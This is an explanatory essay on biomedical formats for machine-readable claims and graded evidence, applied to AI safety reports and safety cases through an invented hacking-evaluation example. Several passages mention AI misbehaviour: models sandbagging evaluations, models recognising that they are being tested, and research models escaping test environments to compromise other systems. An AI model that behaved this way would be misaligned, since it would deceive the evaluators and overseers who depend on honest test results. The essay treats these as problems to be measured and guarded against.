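# Machine-Readable Claims and Graded Evidence in AI Safety Research

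## How a research finding reaches a safety decision

A machine-readable claim is a scientific statement in a fixed format that software can search, compare and trace to its source. Graded evidence is evidence rated by how well it supports a claim. Biomedical researchers have worked on both for about two decades. AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, has much less of either. The people who act on its findings mostly get them as prose, in research papers and in the long reports that AI companies issue about their models.

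It is an open question whether the biomedical practices would improve developers' safety arguments and the way outsiders check them. The question is pressing in late 2026 because many more outsiders may soon have to do this checking. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found plenty of doubt about the state of the science and the field's independence. Giving evaluators access does not settle much by itself, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Outsiders cannot check some findings at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of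 their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

### Evaluations, interpretability, safety cases and oversight

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most official guidance relies on evaluations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US government profile for generative AI as examples, and warns that existing assessments vary widely in rigour, scope and reproducibility.

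Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. For instance, a researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as a separate type, alongside test results and records from real-world operation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched how developers might use interpretability to detect misalignment, where a model has aims its developers did not intend.

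A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator relies on it. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

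Oversight means having a developer's work checked by people who can object to it or overrule it. Outside oversight is oversight by people who do not answer to the developer.

### From a failed hacking test to a release

Consider an invented finding. A developer tests "Model A" on a set of hacking tasks, and the model fails nearly all of them. Here is how the finding might read at each stage on its way to a decision:

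| Stage | Wording of the finding | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | The March version of Model A solved 3 of 60 tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt | |
| System card | Model A performs poorly at finding software vulnerabilities | The token limit, the task set, the model version |
| Safety case | Model A cannot make a non-expert dangerous to critical infrastructure | Doubt about whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
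| Decision | The cyber risk is acceptable, so release goes ahead | The conditions under which the argument holds |

Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue this way. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, already succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks. The example is still useful because each step is simple.

Evaluators often test hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scoring is easy, but interpreting a failure is harder because evaluators cap the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task, and a model can fail because it ran out. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10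 million to 50 million tokens. The larger budget cost about $10 per run on average, which a real attacker could easily afford. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on a task that takes about 14 hours. On a benchmark of health questions, however, tokens beyond the usual budget did not improve results. Because the effect varies by task, there is no standard correction, and a reader who does not know the limit cannot tell what Model A's failure means.

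The finding next appears in the system card, a public report on a model's properties and risks. "Model card" is an older name, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies use the two terms loosely. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), these reports are partly meant to let outsiders scrutinise the methods behind the results, but missing details often prevent this. AISI found that evaluators do not consistently report their token limits, and *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model. Whether developers make checkable claims at all is disputed, and the title of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* states the harsh view.

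Interpretability findings can also lose information at this step. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A judge model scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

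The safety case has to turn a low score into a statement about danger. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the steps for hacking and attached to each one the assumption it needs. Their argument starts from the broad claim and narrows it until a test result can support it:

1. The model poses no unacceptable risk from conventional cyberattacks if it cannot enable any of a list of attack scenarios. This assumes that the list includes the easiest dangerous scenarios, and governments may keep some methods of attack secret.
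2. The model cannot enable a given scenario, such as a technical non-expert finding flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would, if it scores below a threshold on a set of practice tasks. This assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the threshold matches what real apprentices can do.
3. The model truly is below the threshold if it scored below it in the test. This assumes that evaluators drew out its full ability with good prompts, tools and extra training, and that the model did not underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

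Goemans and colleagues list specific reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, such as the possibility that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. They also acknowledge that three of the template's supporting claims rest on no evidence, including the claim that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important ways the test could understate the model's capabilities. Every claim in the template is binary, so it counts as entirely true once a developer has substantiated it. An assumption that experts find barely plausible then looks the same as one that nobody doubts.

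Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate and on what to deploy. A regulator may have less information. Company policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the law requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and these assessments already condense test results.

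The model keeps changing in the meantime, and a statement in a system card has no expiry rule to account for this. Buhl and colleagues include one in their sample safety case, which allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

### A survey of sixteen people

All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the company's research. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five participants at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic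 followed up with them and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It found that one survey participant did not directly answer the question and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. The review applies only to Opus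 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not cover the later Claude Mythos Preview.

### True, well supported, and worth acting on

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate to establish this. METR instead based its agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Whether a claim is true is a separate question from how well a given body of evidence supports it. To judge the support, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Validating Claims About AI* asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often cite for inflated claims about reasoning.

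An experiment alone cannot settle what to do about a claim. Anthropic's policy requires an assessment of the risk and then a separate explanation of whether the benefits justify it. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk outside their template because setting it is a value judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still released the model. Readers who accept that assessment can still disagree about whether the release was right.

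Everyday wording blurs the difference between how probable something is and how good the evidence for that probability is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight numbered claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Those words are part of the claim because they describe the probability of misalignment. They don't indicate the quality of the evidence, which could be anything from a decade of field data to a hunch.

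### The evidence unit

An evidence unit is a record that keeps these things together. It joins one claim, the evidence bearing on it, the origin of that evidence and a grade of support. For Model A it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the March version of Model A, without safeguards, cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding software vulnerabilities.
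- **Evidence:** the model solved 3 of 60 practice tasks, below the score of human apprentices on the same set.
- **Origin:** the developer's own staff ran the test, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and nobody outside has seen the logs.
- **Grade:** low, because of the token limit and the lack of independent review.

A citation points only to a whole document, so the reader must work out which statement in it matters and whether that statement supports or undermines the claim. A model card covers one model and may contain dozens of claims, both strong and weak. Even a very complete card does not grade them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for bringing scattered evaluation reports into one format, includes a completeness score, but that score measures how fully someone reported a test, not how thorough the test was. The proposal also does not address whether a result is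 good enough for any safety purpose. A checklist records that somebody carried out certain steps, but a developer could complete every step of good testing practice and still have a dangerous model. This is why Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is not a checklist.

### How to test a grading scheme

The grade is the weakest part of the record, because a person or a program has to assign it by judgement. One test of a grading scheme is agreement: do independent graders give the same claim the same grade? Raw agreement flatters them. Suppose two graders each rate 100 claims as "high" or "not high". Each says "high" 80 times, and they give the same grade to 80 of the claims. Had they handed out their grades at random in those proportions, they would both have said "high" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and both "not high" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68% by luck. The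 statistic called kappa removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both graders said "high" on 70 claims, both said "not high" on 10, and they split on 20. Kappa is low because each grader marked 20 claims "not high", but the other agreed on only half of them. Those doubtful claims are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to catch. Kappa also depends on the mix of grades. If each grader had said "high" half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

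Graders can agree and still be wrong. Two people who both graded claims by the length of the report would reach a kappa of 1. The other test is predictive validity, which is whether later evidence contradicts claims with higher grades less often. To measure it, researchers fix the grades, wait for new studies, and count how many claims at each grade those studies contradict. If the new studies contradict "high" claims as often as "low" ones, the grades don't help a decision-maker.

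Waiting for claims to be tested is awkward in AI because new versions come out so quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and by November 12 cheema was criticising the system card for Mythos 5.2. Many claims about a single version will go out of use before anyone tests them. Claims about methods, such as whether a set of practice tasks predicts real hacking ability, last longer, so they may be better for testing whether grades are meaningful.

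## Writing a scientific claim so that a machine can read it

The claim about Model A is an English sentence, and another developer could make the same claim in different words. Someone would have to read both sentences to notice that they match. Biomedicine has too many claims for people to compare by reading, so researchers have looked for ways to write claims that software can compare.

The simplest machine-readable claim is a triple, made up of a subject, a predicate (the type of relation) and an object, such as "CENPJ – is associated with – Seckel syndrome". CENPJ is a gene, and Seckel syndrome is a rare inherited disorder of growth. Each element has an identifier as well as a name. The gene is number 55835 in one public database and the disease is number 210600 in another, so software can find every triple about either one, whatever name an author used. Many identifiers come from an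 ontology, a controlled vocabulary that defines types of things and the relations allowed between them. Researchers usually write triples in a web standard called RDF (Resource Description Framework).

A bare triple doesn't show who made the claim or why anybody should believe it. A nanopublication adds this information. It is a small machine-readable package with three parts: the assertion, which is the claim itself; the provenance, which records how the claim came about; and the publication information, which records who made the package, when, and on what terms others may use it. ficolo (2019) posted a complete example on the code-sharing site GitHub. In plain English, its triples are:

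| Part | Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Association 1 | is a | statistical association |
| | Association 1 | refers to | gene 55835 (CENPJ) |
| | Association 1 | refers to | disease 210600 (Seckel syndrome) |
| | Association 1 | has measurement value | P-value 1 |
| | P-value 1 | is a | probability value |
| | P-value 1 | has value | 0.0000656 |
| | Association 1 | has comment | an English sentence that gives the p-value as 0.00066 |
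| Provenance | the assertion | derives from | text-mined profiles of genes and diseases, 1980–2010 |
| | the assertion | results from | a matching of those profiles |
| Publication information | the nanopublication | has authors | two researchers, by ID number |
| | the nanopublication | has creator | a third researcher, by ID number |
| | the nanopublication | has creation date | 28 March 2012 |
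| | the nanopublication | has licence | Creative Commons Attribution 3.0 |
| | the nanopublication | has rights holder | biosemantics.org |

The claim needs several triples because the p-value belongs to the association, not to the gene or the disease. According to the provenance, the p-value came from software that matched text-mined profiles, not from a comparison of patients with healthy people, as a reader would normally assume. The example also contains a mistake. The p-value in the English comment is about ten times the machine-readable one, and the format doesn't check that the two agree.

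Provenance and publication information can describe events decades apart. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woodpecker that ate a bark beetle in a conifer wood in 1962. A paper reported this in 1985, a database of bird diets later included it, and a software tool turned the database entry into a nanopublication. If the nanopublication names the wrong prey, a reader can trace which step introduced the error.

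The identifier of a current nanopublication also contains a hash, a code that software computes from the entire content. Any change to the content changes the hash, so nobody can quietly reword a claim after others have cited it. To correct or withdraw a nanopublication, its author publishes a new one that points to the old one. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes a system in which the old one stays available but is flagged as invalid. If Anthropic had published its claim about the survey of 16 staff this way, the original wording would have stayed visible after any correction.

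The format can't ensure that people record provenance well. *GAP Enhancing Semantic Interoperability of Genomic Datasets and Provenance Through Nanopublications* (2021) cites earlier work that found a substantial share of nanopublications lacked sound provenance. Many credited only the person who made the package, not the scientists who made the claim. Good provenance lets users of the gene–disease database DisGeNET filter out claims that experts haven't reviewed. In *Publishing DisGeNET as Nanopublications*, Queralt-Rosinach, Kuhn and colleagues labelled each of the database's 940,034 assertions with a class of evidence. Text-mining software had extracted 95% of them, experts had reviewed 4%, and the other 1% were inferences from animal studies.

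### Sentences, arguments and logic

Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications*, thought it unrealistic to require a formal assertion for every scientific result. They proposed allowing an English sentence instead if it follows four rules, abbreviated AIDA. The sentence must be atomic (it expresses one thought), independent (it stands alone, without words such as "this effect" or "we"), declarative (it could be true or false) and absolute (it leaves out phrases like "probably" and "the evaluation showed that"). For example, "Our results suggest that mosquitoes probably transmit malaria" would become "Mosquitoes transmit malaria."

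The rules are easy to learn. Sixteen scientists with a background in biology and medicine, who had never heard of the rules, rewrote short conclusions from published abstracts. They produced 163 sentences at about 90 seconds each, including the time to learn the rules. Of these, 70% were accurate and followed every rule. The scientists broke the absoluteness rule most often, in 15% of sentences. But because the sentences are in English, two people can still word the same claim differently. Kuhn and colleagues relied on clustering software to suggest matches and on users to reject the wrong ones.

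Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2013), in *Micropublications*, complained instead that existing formats recorded statements but not the evidence behind them. They cite an analysis of more than 300 papers on one neuromuscular disorder, which found that reviews in reputable journals presented statements as facts although the citations led back to no evidence. A micropublication can be as small as one statement with the name of its source, but in its full form it is a network in which statements, data and methods support or challenge one another.

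One of their examples is a paper on Alzheimer's disease, whose main claim is that the drug rapamycin reverses the disease in genetically engineered mice by inhibiting a biological pathway called mTOR. Four things support the claim: a statement that rapamycin inhibits mTOR, a statement that these mice are a reasonable model of the disease, data comparing treated with untreated mice, and the methods that produced the data. The two statements link to the earlier papers that support them. A critic who doubts the mouse model can attach a challenge to the statement about the mice, and software will infer that the main claim is under challenge too. The claim stays in its author's words, and translating it into a formal language is optional.

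The "super-pattern" of Bucur, Ceolin and Kuhn (2021), in *Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics*, goes furthest towards logic. It is a template with five slots, here filled with a claim about mutations in a gene called STX1B:

- **Context:** human
- **Subject:** STX1B mutation
- **Qualifier:** frequently
- **Relation:** co-occurs with
- **Object:** epilepsy

The relation and the qualifier come from fixed lists, and each qualifier stands for a number. "Always" means 100% of cases, "generally" at least 90%, "mostly" at least 50%, "frequently" at least 10% and "sometimes" at least 0.1%. "Never" means 0%, and the other negatives mirror the positives, so "generally not" means at most 10%. The STX1B claim therefore translates into a conditional probability:

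P(the same person has epilepsy | a person has an STX1B mutation) ≥ 0.10

A writer can also put "can" before any qualifier, which changes the claim from what happens to what is possible. For example, a new treatment may be able to cure a disease in 90% of cases even if nobody has received it yet.

Bucur and colleagues designed the template using 50 claims from randomly chosen papers in many fields, then tried it on 25 more. It fitted 68 of the 75, and the other seven were simple enough for a plain triple. Agreeing on how to fill the slots was harder. The four researchers, all experts in this kind of work, formalized the 25 new claims separately and then judged the results. All four agreed on a best version for only 2 of the 25 claims. After discussion they agreed on 21, although they warn that social pressure may have contributed. Existing vocabularies also had usable identifiers for only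 18 of the 128 terms needed for the first 50 claims.

Several other ontologies cover some of the same topics, including SWAN for hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease, EXPO for experiments, BEL for biological relations and ORCA for degrees of certainty.

### The formalization papers

The biggest practical test of the super-pattern was a special issue of the journal *Data Science*, reported as a field study in *Nanopublication-based semantic publishing and reviewing* (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023). Each "formalization paper" in the issue restated one claim from an already published article as a nanopublication. The organisers invited only researchers with some experience of RDF and similar technologies, because the software was still rough. Twenty people from 12 institutions replied, and 18 of them went on to publish a total of 15 papers.

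Each author had to choose a claim, fill in the five slots, define any missing terms, and respond to reviews, which were themselves nanopublications. Authors had to create 26 of the 44 terms they used. The organisers ran 24 individual help sessions over eight months. The 15 papers received 165 review comments and went through 25 revisions, and all were accepted.

The authors answered an anonymous questionnaire, which drew 19 responses from 18 people. On a scale where 5 meant "very easy", they rated understanding the idea of a formalization paper at 4.32 and filling the slots at about 3. They rated their confidence in their own formalizations at 4 out of 5.

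In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer objected that nobody had shown the approach to be useful to most biomedical researchers, since a small, self-selected group had done the work and then evaluated itself. The reviewer wanted working biomedical researchers to judge the results, excluding data scientists and computer scientists. After revisions, the same reviewer accepted the study as a proof of principle, which seems fair. The study showed that willing experts can publish claims in this form with a lot of help, but it didn't measure whether this made claims easier to find, compare or check.

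The reviewer also compared formal claims with their sources. The title of the original article on STX1B states that mutations "cause fever-associated epilepsy syndromes". The formal version leaves out both the fever and the causation. A second formal claim, about a protein in rat brain cells, uses the qualifier "generally", but the 90% figure is not in the source. Bucur and colleagues acknowledge that it was their own best guess.

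The loss of "cause" was deliberate, though. During the special issue's review, someone suggested a causal relation for the STX1B claim, and an author refused because the article seemed to prove only a correlation. The format exposed this disagreement by making the author pick one relation from a list. In prose, "implicate" or "is linked to" would have covered both readings.

### Hedges, negatives and model versions

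Biomedical examples tend to be positive statements about stable things such as genes. Safety claims are often harder to write down. The claim about Model A is negative, it holds only for the March version, and a careful developer might add "probably". It does fit the super-pattern:

- **Context:** technical non-expert
- **Subject:** use of the March version of Model A without safeguards
- **Qualifier:** can never
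- **Relation:** enables
- **Object:** finding software vulnerabilities as well as a cybersecurity apprentice

The formats put the three awkward words in different places:

| Format | "Probably" | "Cannot" | "March version" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | No slot | Needs a special predicate, such as "fails to enable" | Subject identifier |
| AIDA sentence | Moves to the provenance | Stays in the sentence | Stays in the sentence |
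| Micropublication | Stays in the sentence | Stays in the sentence | Stays in the sentence |
| Super-pattern | No slot | Qualifier | Subject or context |

The super-pattern's qualifier expresses how often something happens, not how sure anybody is, so "probably" doesn't belong there. If a developer translated "probably cannot" as "can generally not", doubt about whether the model could help anyone would become a confident claim that it could help at most 10% of non-experts. Bucur and colleagues say that certainty needs a separate model, such as ORCA.

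AIDA moves the hedge out of the assertion, which suits an evidence unit because the unit has a grade to record it. This works badly when the probability is the content of the claim, as in Anthropic's statement that severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Without the hedge, software that read only the assertion would find either "The model is severely misaligned", which is close to the opposite of what Anthropic claimed, or "The model is not severely misaligned", which is stronger than what it claimed.

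The "can" in the super-pattern is valuable for negative claims because the writer has to choose between "does not" and "cannot", which are easily confused in prose. Model A's 5% success rate fits the statement that the model generally does not solve such tasks under the same token limit. "Cannot" is a much stronger claim, because it covers every prompt, tool and token budget that somebody might try.

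Nobody seems to have tested this part of the super-pattern. None of the 75 claims in the 2021 study or the 15 in the field study used "can" with a negative qualifier, which is the form that "the model cannot do X" requires. The list is also too coarse for safety work. It has nothing between "never" and "at most 10%", so a developer would have to choose between a claim that no test can establish and one too weak to reassure anybody. The only negative claim in the field study, that relative brain cortex size "never" affects the size of social groups, has a similar problem, because failing to find an effect can't show that it is absent in 100% of cases.

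Versions are easier to handle in principle. If "March version of Model A" has its own identifier, a search for claims about the April version will not return the March result, so nobody can apply it to the April version by accident. But this works only if somebody creates the identifier and everyone uses it. If an outside evaluator defines a separate term for the March version, software will treat the evaluator's findings as being about a different model. Test conditions raise the same issue. If a token limit appears only in the name of a term, software will treat it as plain text, and if it appears only in the provenance, the assertion itself will look unconditional.

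### Who makes nanopublications

Nanodash's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026) reports that an older network of servers preserves about 11 million nanopublications, most of them unsigned, and that the current registry tracks roughly 80,000 signed ones. People wrote very few of these nanopublications one by one.

The older collection has hardly grown in eight years. In 2018, Kuhn and colleagues counted 10.8 million nanopublications in it, with just 41 distinct identifiers for authors and creators, some of which belonged to software tools. Most of the records came from converting existing databases in bulk. The total also includes repeated releases of the same data, such as four versions of DisGeNET and 21 of a database of biological pathways, so the number of distinct claims is much smaller.

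The signed records better reflect current use. On 4 May 2026 the registry held 79,672 of them from 616 signers. Among those that could be matched to a known signer, a single bot had signed about 41%, and the top ten signers accounted for roughly 87%. The remaining signers averaged about 16 each. The records also include retractions, templates and endorsements of other users, which are nanopublications but not scientific claims.

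A lack of incentive is a more likely obstacle to adoption than server capacity. Clark and colleagues wrote in 2013 that scientists have an incentive to publish their claims but little incentive to formalize them, and an earlier scheme that asked authors for machine-readable abstracts had already faltered. Server capacity appears sufficient, since the new infrastructure answered thousands of queries a second in a test with up to 400,000 stored records.

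Some publishers and developers are trying to make formal claims easier to write. Researchers can now include nanopublications in their *Biodiversity Data Journal* manuscripts, according to Pensoft's *FAIRer knowledge with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal*. The templates suit simple facts, such as that wolves occur in forests or that a grass snake ate a tree frog. *Nanoarguments* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a project that began in April 2026 and aims to turn online discussions between researchers into machine-readable records of evidence, starting with a few pilot groups. Knowledge Pixels, a company that develops the technology, offers a nanopublication "skill" for AI agents. Agents could make formal claims much easier to write, but somebody would still have to check them against the source, and the STX1B case shows that even experts can disagree about what a source claims.

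## Recording where evidence came from

To check a formal claim against its source, a reader needs to know what the source was and what people or programs did to it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard format for recording this. It has three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity is a step that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an entity or activity.

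W3C's *PROV Primer* introduces the format with a chart for an article headed "Crime rises in cities". The machine-readable version in CellML's *PROV-O Primer example* contains these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | generated by | drawing step |
| Drawing step | used | combined table |
| Combined table | generated by | combining step |
| Combining step | used | dataset |
| Combining step | used | list of regions |

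Someone who doubts the chart can follow the links back to the dataset and the list of regions and check both. Other links lead to agents, such as the analyst who drew the chart.

The format would also suit the test of Model A. The 60 tasks and the March version of the model are entities. The test run is an activity that used both and generated a log. Scoring is a second activity that used the log and generated the result of 3 out of 60. The developer's staff are the agents. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes attaching PROV records to structured arguments like those in safety cases. An auditor could then see which evidence supports a claim and whether a person or an AI model drafted that part of the argument.

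### Identifiers that reveal changes

Records of where evidence came from are of little use if someone can alter them unnoticed. Kuhn and Dumontier (2014) explain in *Trusty URIs* how the hash in a nanopublication's identifier exposes changes to that nanopublication and also protects whatever it cites. Suppose a safety case cites a test record, the test record cites a log, and both citations use identifiers that contain hashes. If the developer edits the log, its hash will no longer match the citation in the test record. If the developer then updates that citation to match, the test record's hash changes and no longer matches the citation in the safety case. Anyone who has the identifier of the original safety case can therefore detect a change to any record it cites, directly or indirectly.

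Software computes the hash from the triples in a fixed order, so the same content keeps its identifier when someone saves it in another file format. A nanopublication has to contain its own identifier, which depends on its content, so the software leaves a blank where the hash will go, computes the hash, and then fills in the blank. To verify the record later, it restores the blank and computes the hash again.

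Kuhn and Dumontier acknowledge that an author can still change a record and its identifier together if nobody else has linked to the original. A developer could therefore rewrite a test record that has never left the company. To prevent this, the developer could send the identifier to an outside reviewer on the day of the test. The reviewer wouldn't need to see the confidential log then, but could later check that the log they were shown was the original. Sending the identifier wouldn't reveal test runs that the developer never recorded.

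### Labels for types of evidence

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do, and databases use it to make claims such as "this protein repairs DNA". Each claim has a code for the type of evidence behind it. For instance, IDA ("inferred from direct assay") means that somebody tested the function in a laboratory, and IEA ("inferred from electronic annotation") means that software assigned it.

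These codes correspond to terms in a larger vocabulary, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO). Its developers originally created it for Gene Ontology claims, according to *Standardized description of scientific evidence using the Evidence Ontology (ECO)*. *ECO, the Evidence & Conclusion Ontology* (Giglio, Tauber and colleagues, 2018) reported that it had more than 1,500 terms, and dozens of databases were using it by the time of its 2022 update, *ECO*. The terms cover both the type of evidence and how someone turned it into a claim, so a user can search for experimental results that a human curator has reviewed.

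ECO terms describe the type of evidence but don't grade its quality. A direct assay is usually better evidence than a software prediction, but a careful assay and a careless one get the same label.

### Statements, evidence lines and evidence items

A type label also doesn't show how several pieces of evidence combine into a case for a claim. Brush, Shefchek and Haendel (2016), in *SEPIO*, developed a model for this, the Scientific Evidence and Provenance Information Ontology. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a standards body, built its Variant Annotation Specification on SEPIO and approved it in June 2025. The specification covers claims about genetic variants, which are differences in DNA between people or between a tumour and healthy tissue. It has four main levels:

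| SEPIO in 2016 | GA4GH | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Proposition | A certain variant of the gene BRCA2 causes breast cancer |
| Assertion | Statement | One laboratory's declaration, on one occasion, that this is true |
| Evidence line | Evidence line | An argument from the variant's frequency in the population, which gives moderate support |
| Data item | Evidence item | The frequency figures from a public database |

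Separating the proposition from the statement lets different people take a position on the same claim. For example, Brush and colleagues describe five evidence lines on whether a genetic variant causes Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. In one, six patients with the variant had reduced activity of the relevant enzyme. In another, population databases contained many people with two copies of the variant, which is surprising if it causes a rare disease. Three laboratories each relied on a different selection of the five and reached opposing conclusions. The SEPIO record shows which evidence each laboratory used, so a reader can see whether they disagree about the data or about what it means.

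The same structure would suit METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report, in which METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but relied on different evidence. SEPIO could represent this as one proposition and two statements with different evidence lines. A database that recorded only each organisation's verdict would omit the difference in evidence.

GA4GH's format lets users give each statement a "strength", but the term's ambiguity is a weakness for safety claims. GA4GH's *Statement* lets users decide whether it means confidence that the proposition is true or the strength of the evidence for it, and they may use words such as "high" that fit either meaning. A developer could record "high" for a claim that it thought very likely to be true but had little evidence for, and an outside reader might think the evidence was strong.

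Most fields are also optional. In GA4GH's *Evidence Line*, the only required fields are the record's type and its direction, which is "supports", "disputes" or "neutral". The core model therefore allows an evidence line with no evidence items, strength or named source, though formats for particular uses can require more. Real records can be sparse too. ClinGen's *Evidence Lines* describes a GA4GH-style version of ClinVar, a large public database of variant classifications. In that version, classifications of inherited variants have no evidence lines.

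The format is still new. GA4GH's *Modeling Foundations* documents version 1.0.1, and GA4GH marks both statements and evidence lines for "trial use", so they may change. SEPIO's current general model is a draft. According to GA4GH's *Introduction*, though, one tool already uses the format to send classifications from CIViC, an open database of cancer variants, to ClinVar.

CIViC's basic record is the evidence item, which summarises what one publication shows about one claim. GA4GH discusses item 5682, whose fields include:

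- **Source:** a paper, identified by its number in the PubMed database
- **Direction:** supports
- **Level:** C, which CIViC uses for case studies
- **Summary:** free text that explains the evidence

Despite its name, a CIViC evidence item corresponds to an evidence line in GA4GH's format, because it already contains a judgement of direction and strength. The summary for item 5682 gives two arguments: the variant and the disease occur together within families, and the patients' symptoms are highly specific to the gene. CIViC treats everything in the paper as one evidence line, but the same paper would yield two under the American College of Medical Genetics (ACMG) guidelines for classifying variants. The number of evidence lines behind a claim therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know how the curators divided the evidence.

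### Three papers, one dataset

GA4GH defines an evidence line as an "independent" argument, but the two arguments in item 5682 come from the same paper and could share its mistakes. GA4GH's guidance on splitting evidence requires only that each argument be meaningful by itself. The 2016 definition is more useful for judging how much evidence there is, because it groups all the information from a single line of inquiry.

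Suppose three papers report that a variant causes a disease, and a reader initially thinks this is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the papers studied separate groups of patients, and their errors are unrelated, the reader can multiply the odds by 3 for each paper:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or a probability of about 87%

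Now suppose all three papers analysed the same patient registry. If the registry recorded the wrong diagnosis for many patients, all three could be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case where the second and third papers only repeat the first analysis, the reader should multiply by 3 once:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or a probability of about 43%

The three papers are one line of evidence. A second team reanalyzing the data might catch an arithmetic mistake by the first, but it can't correct a wrong diagnosis in the registry.

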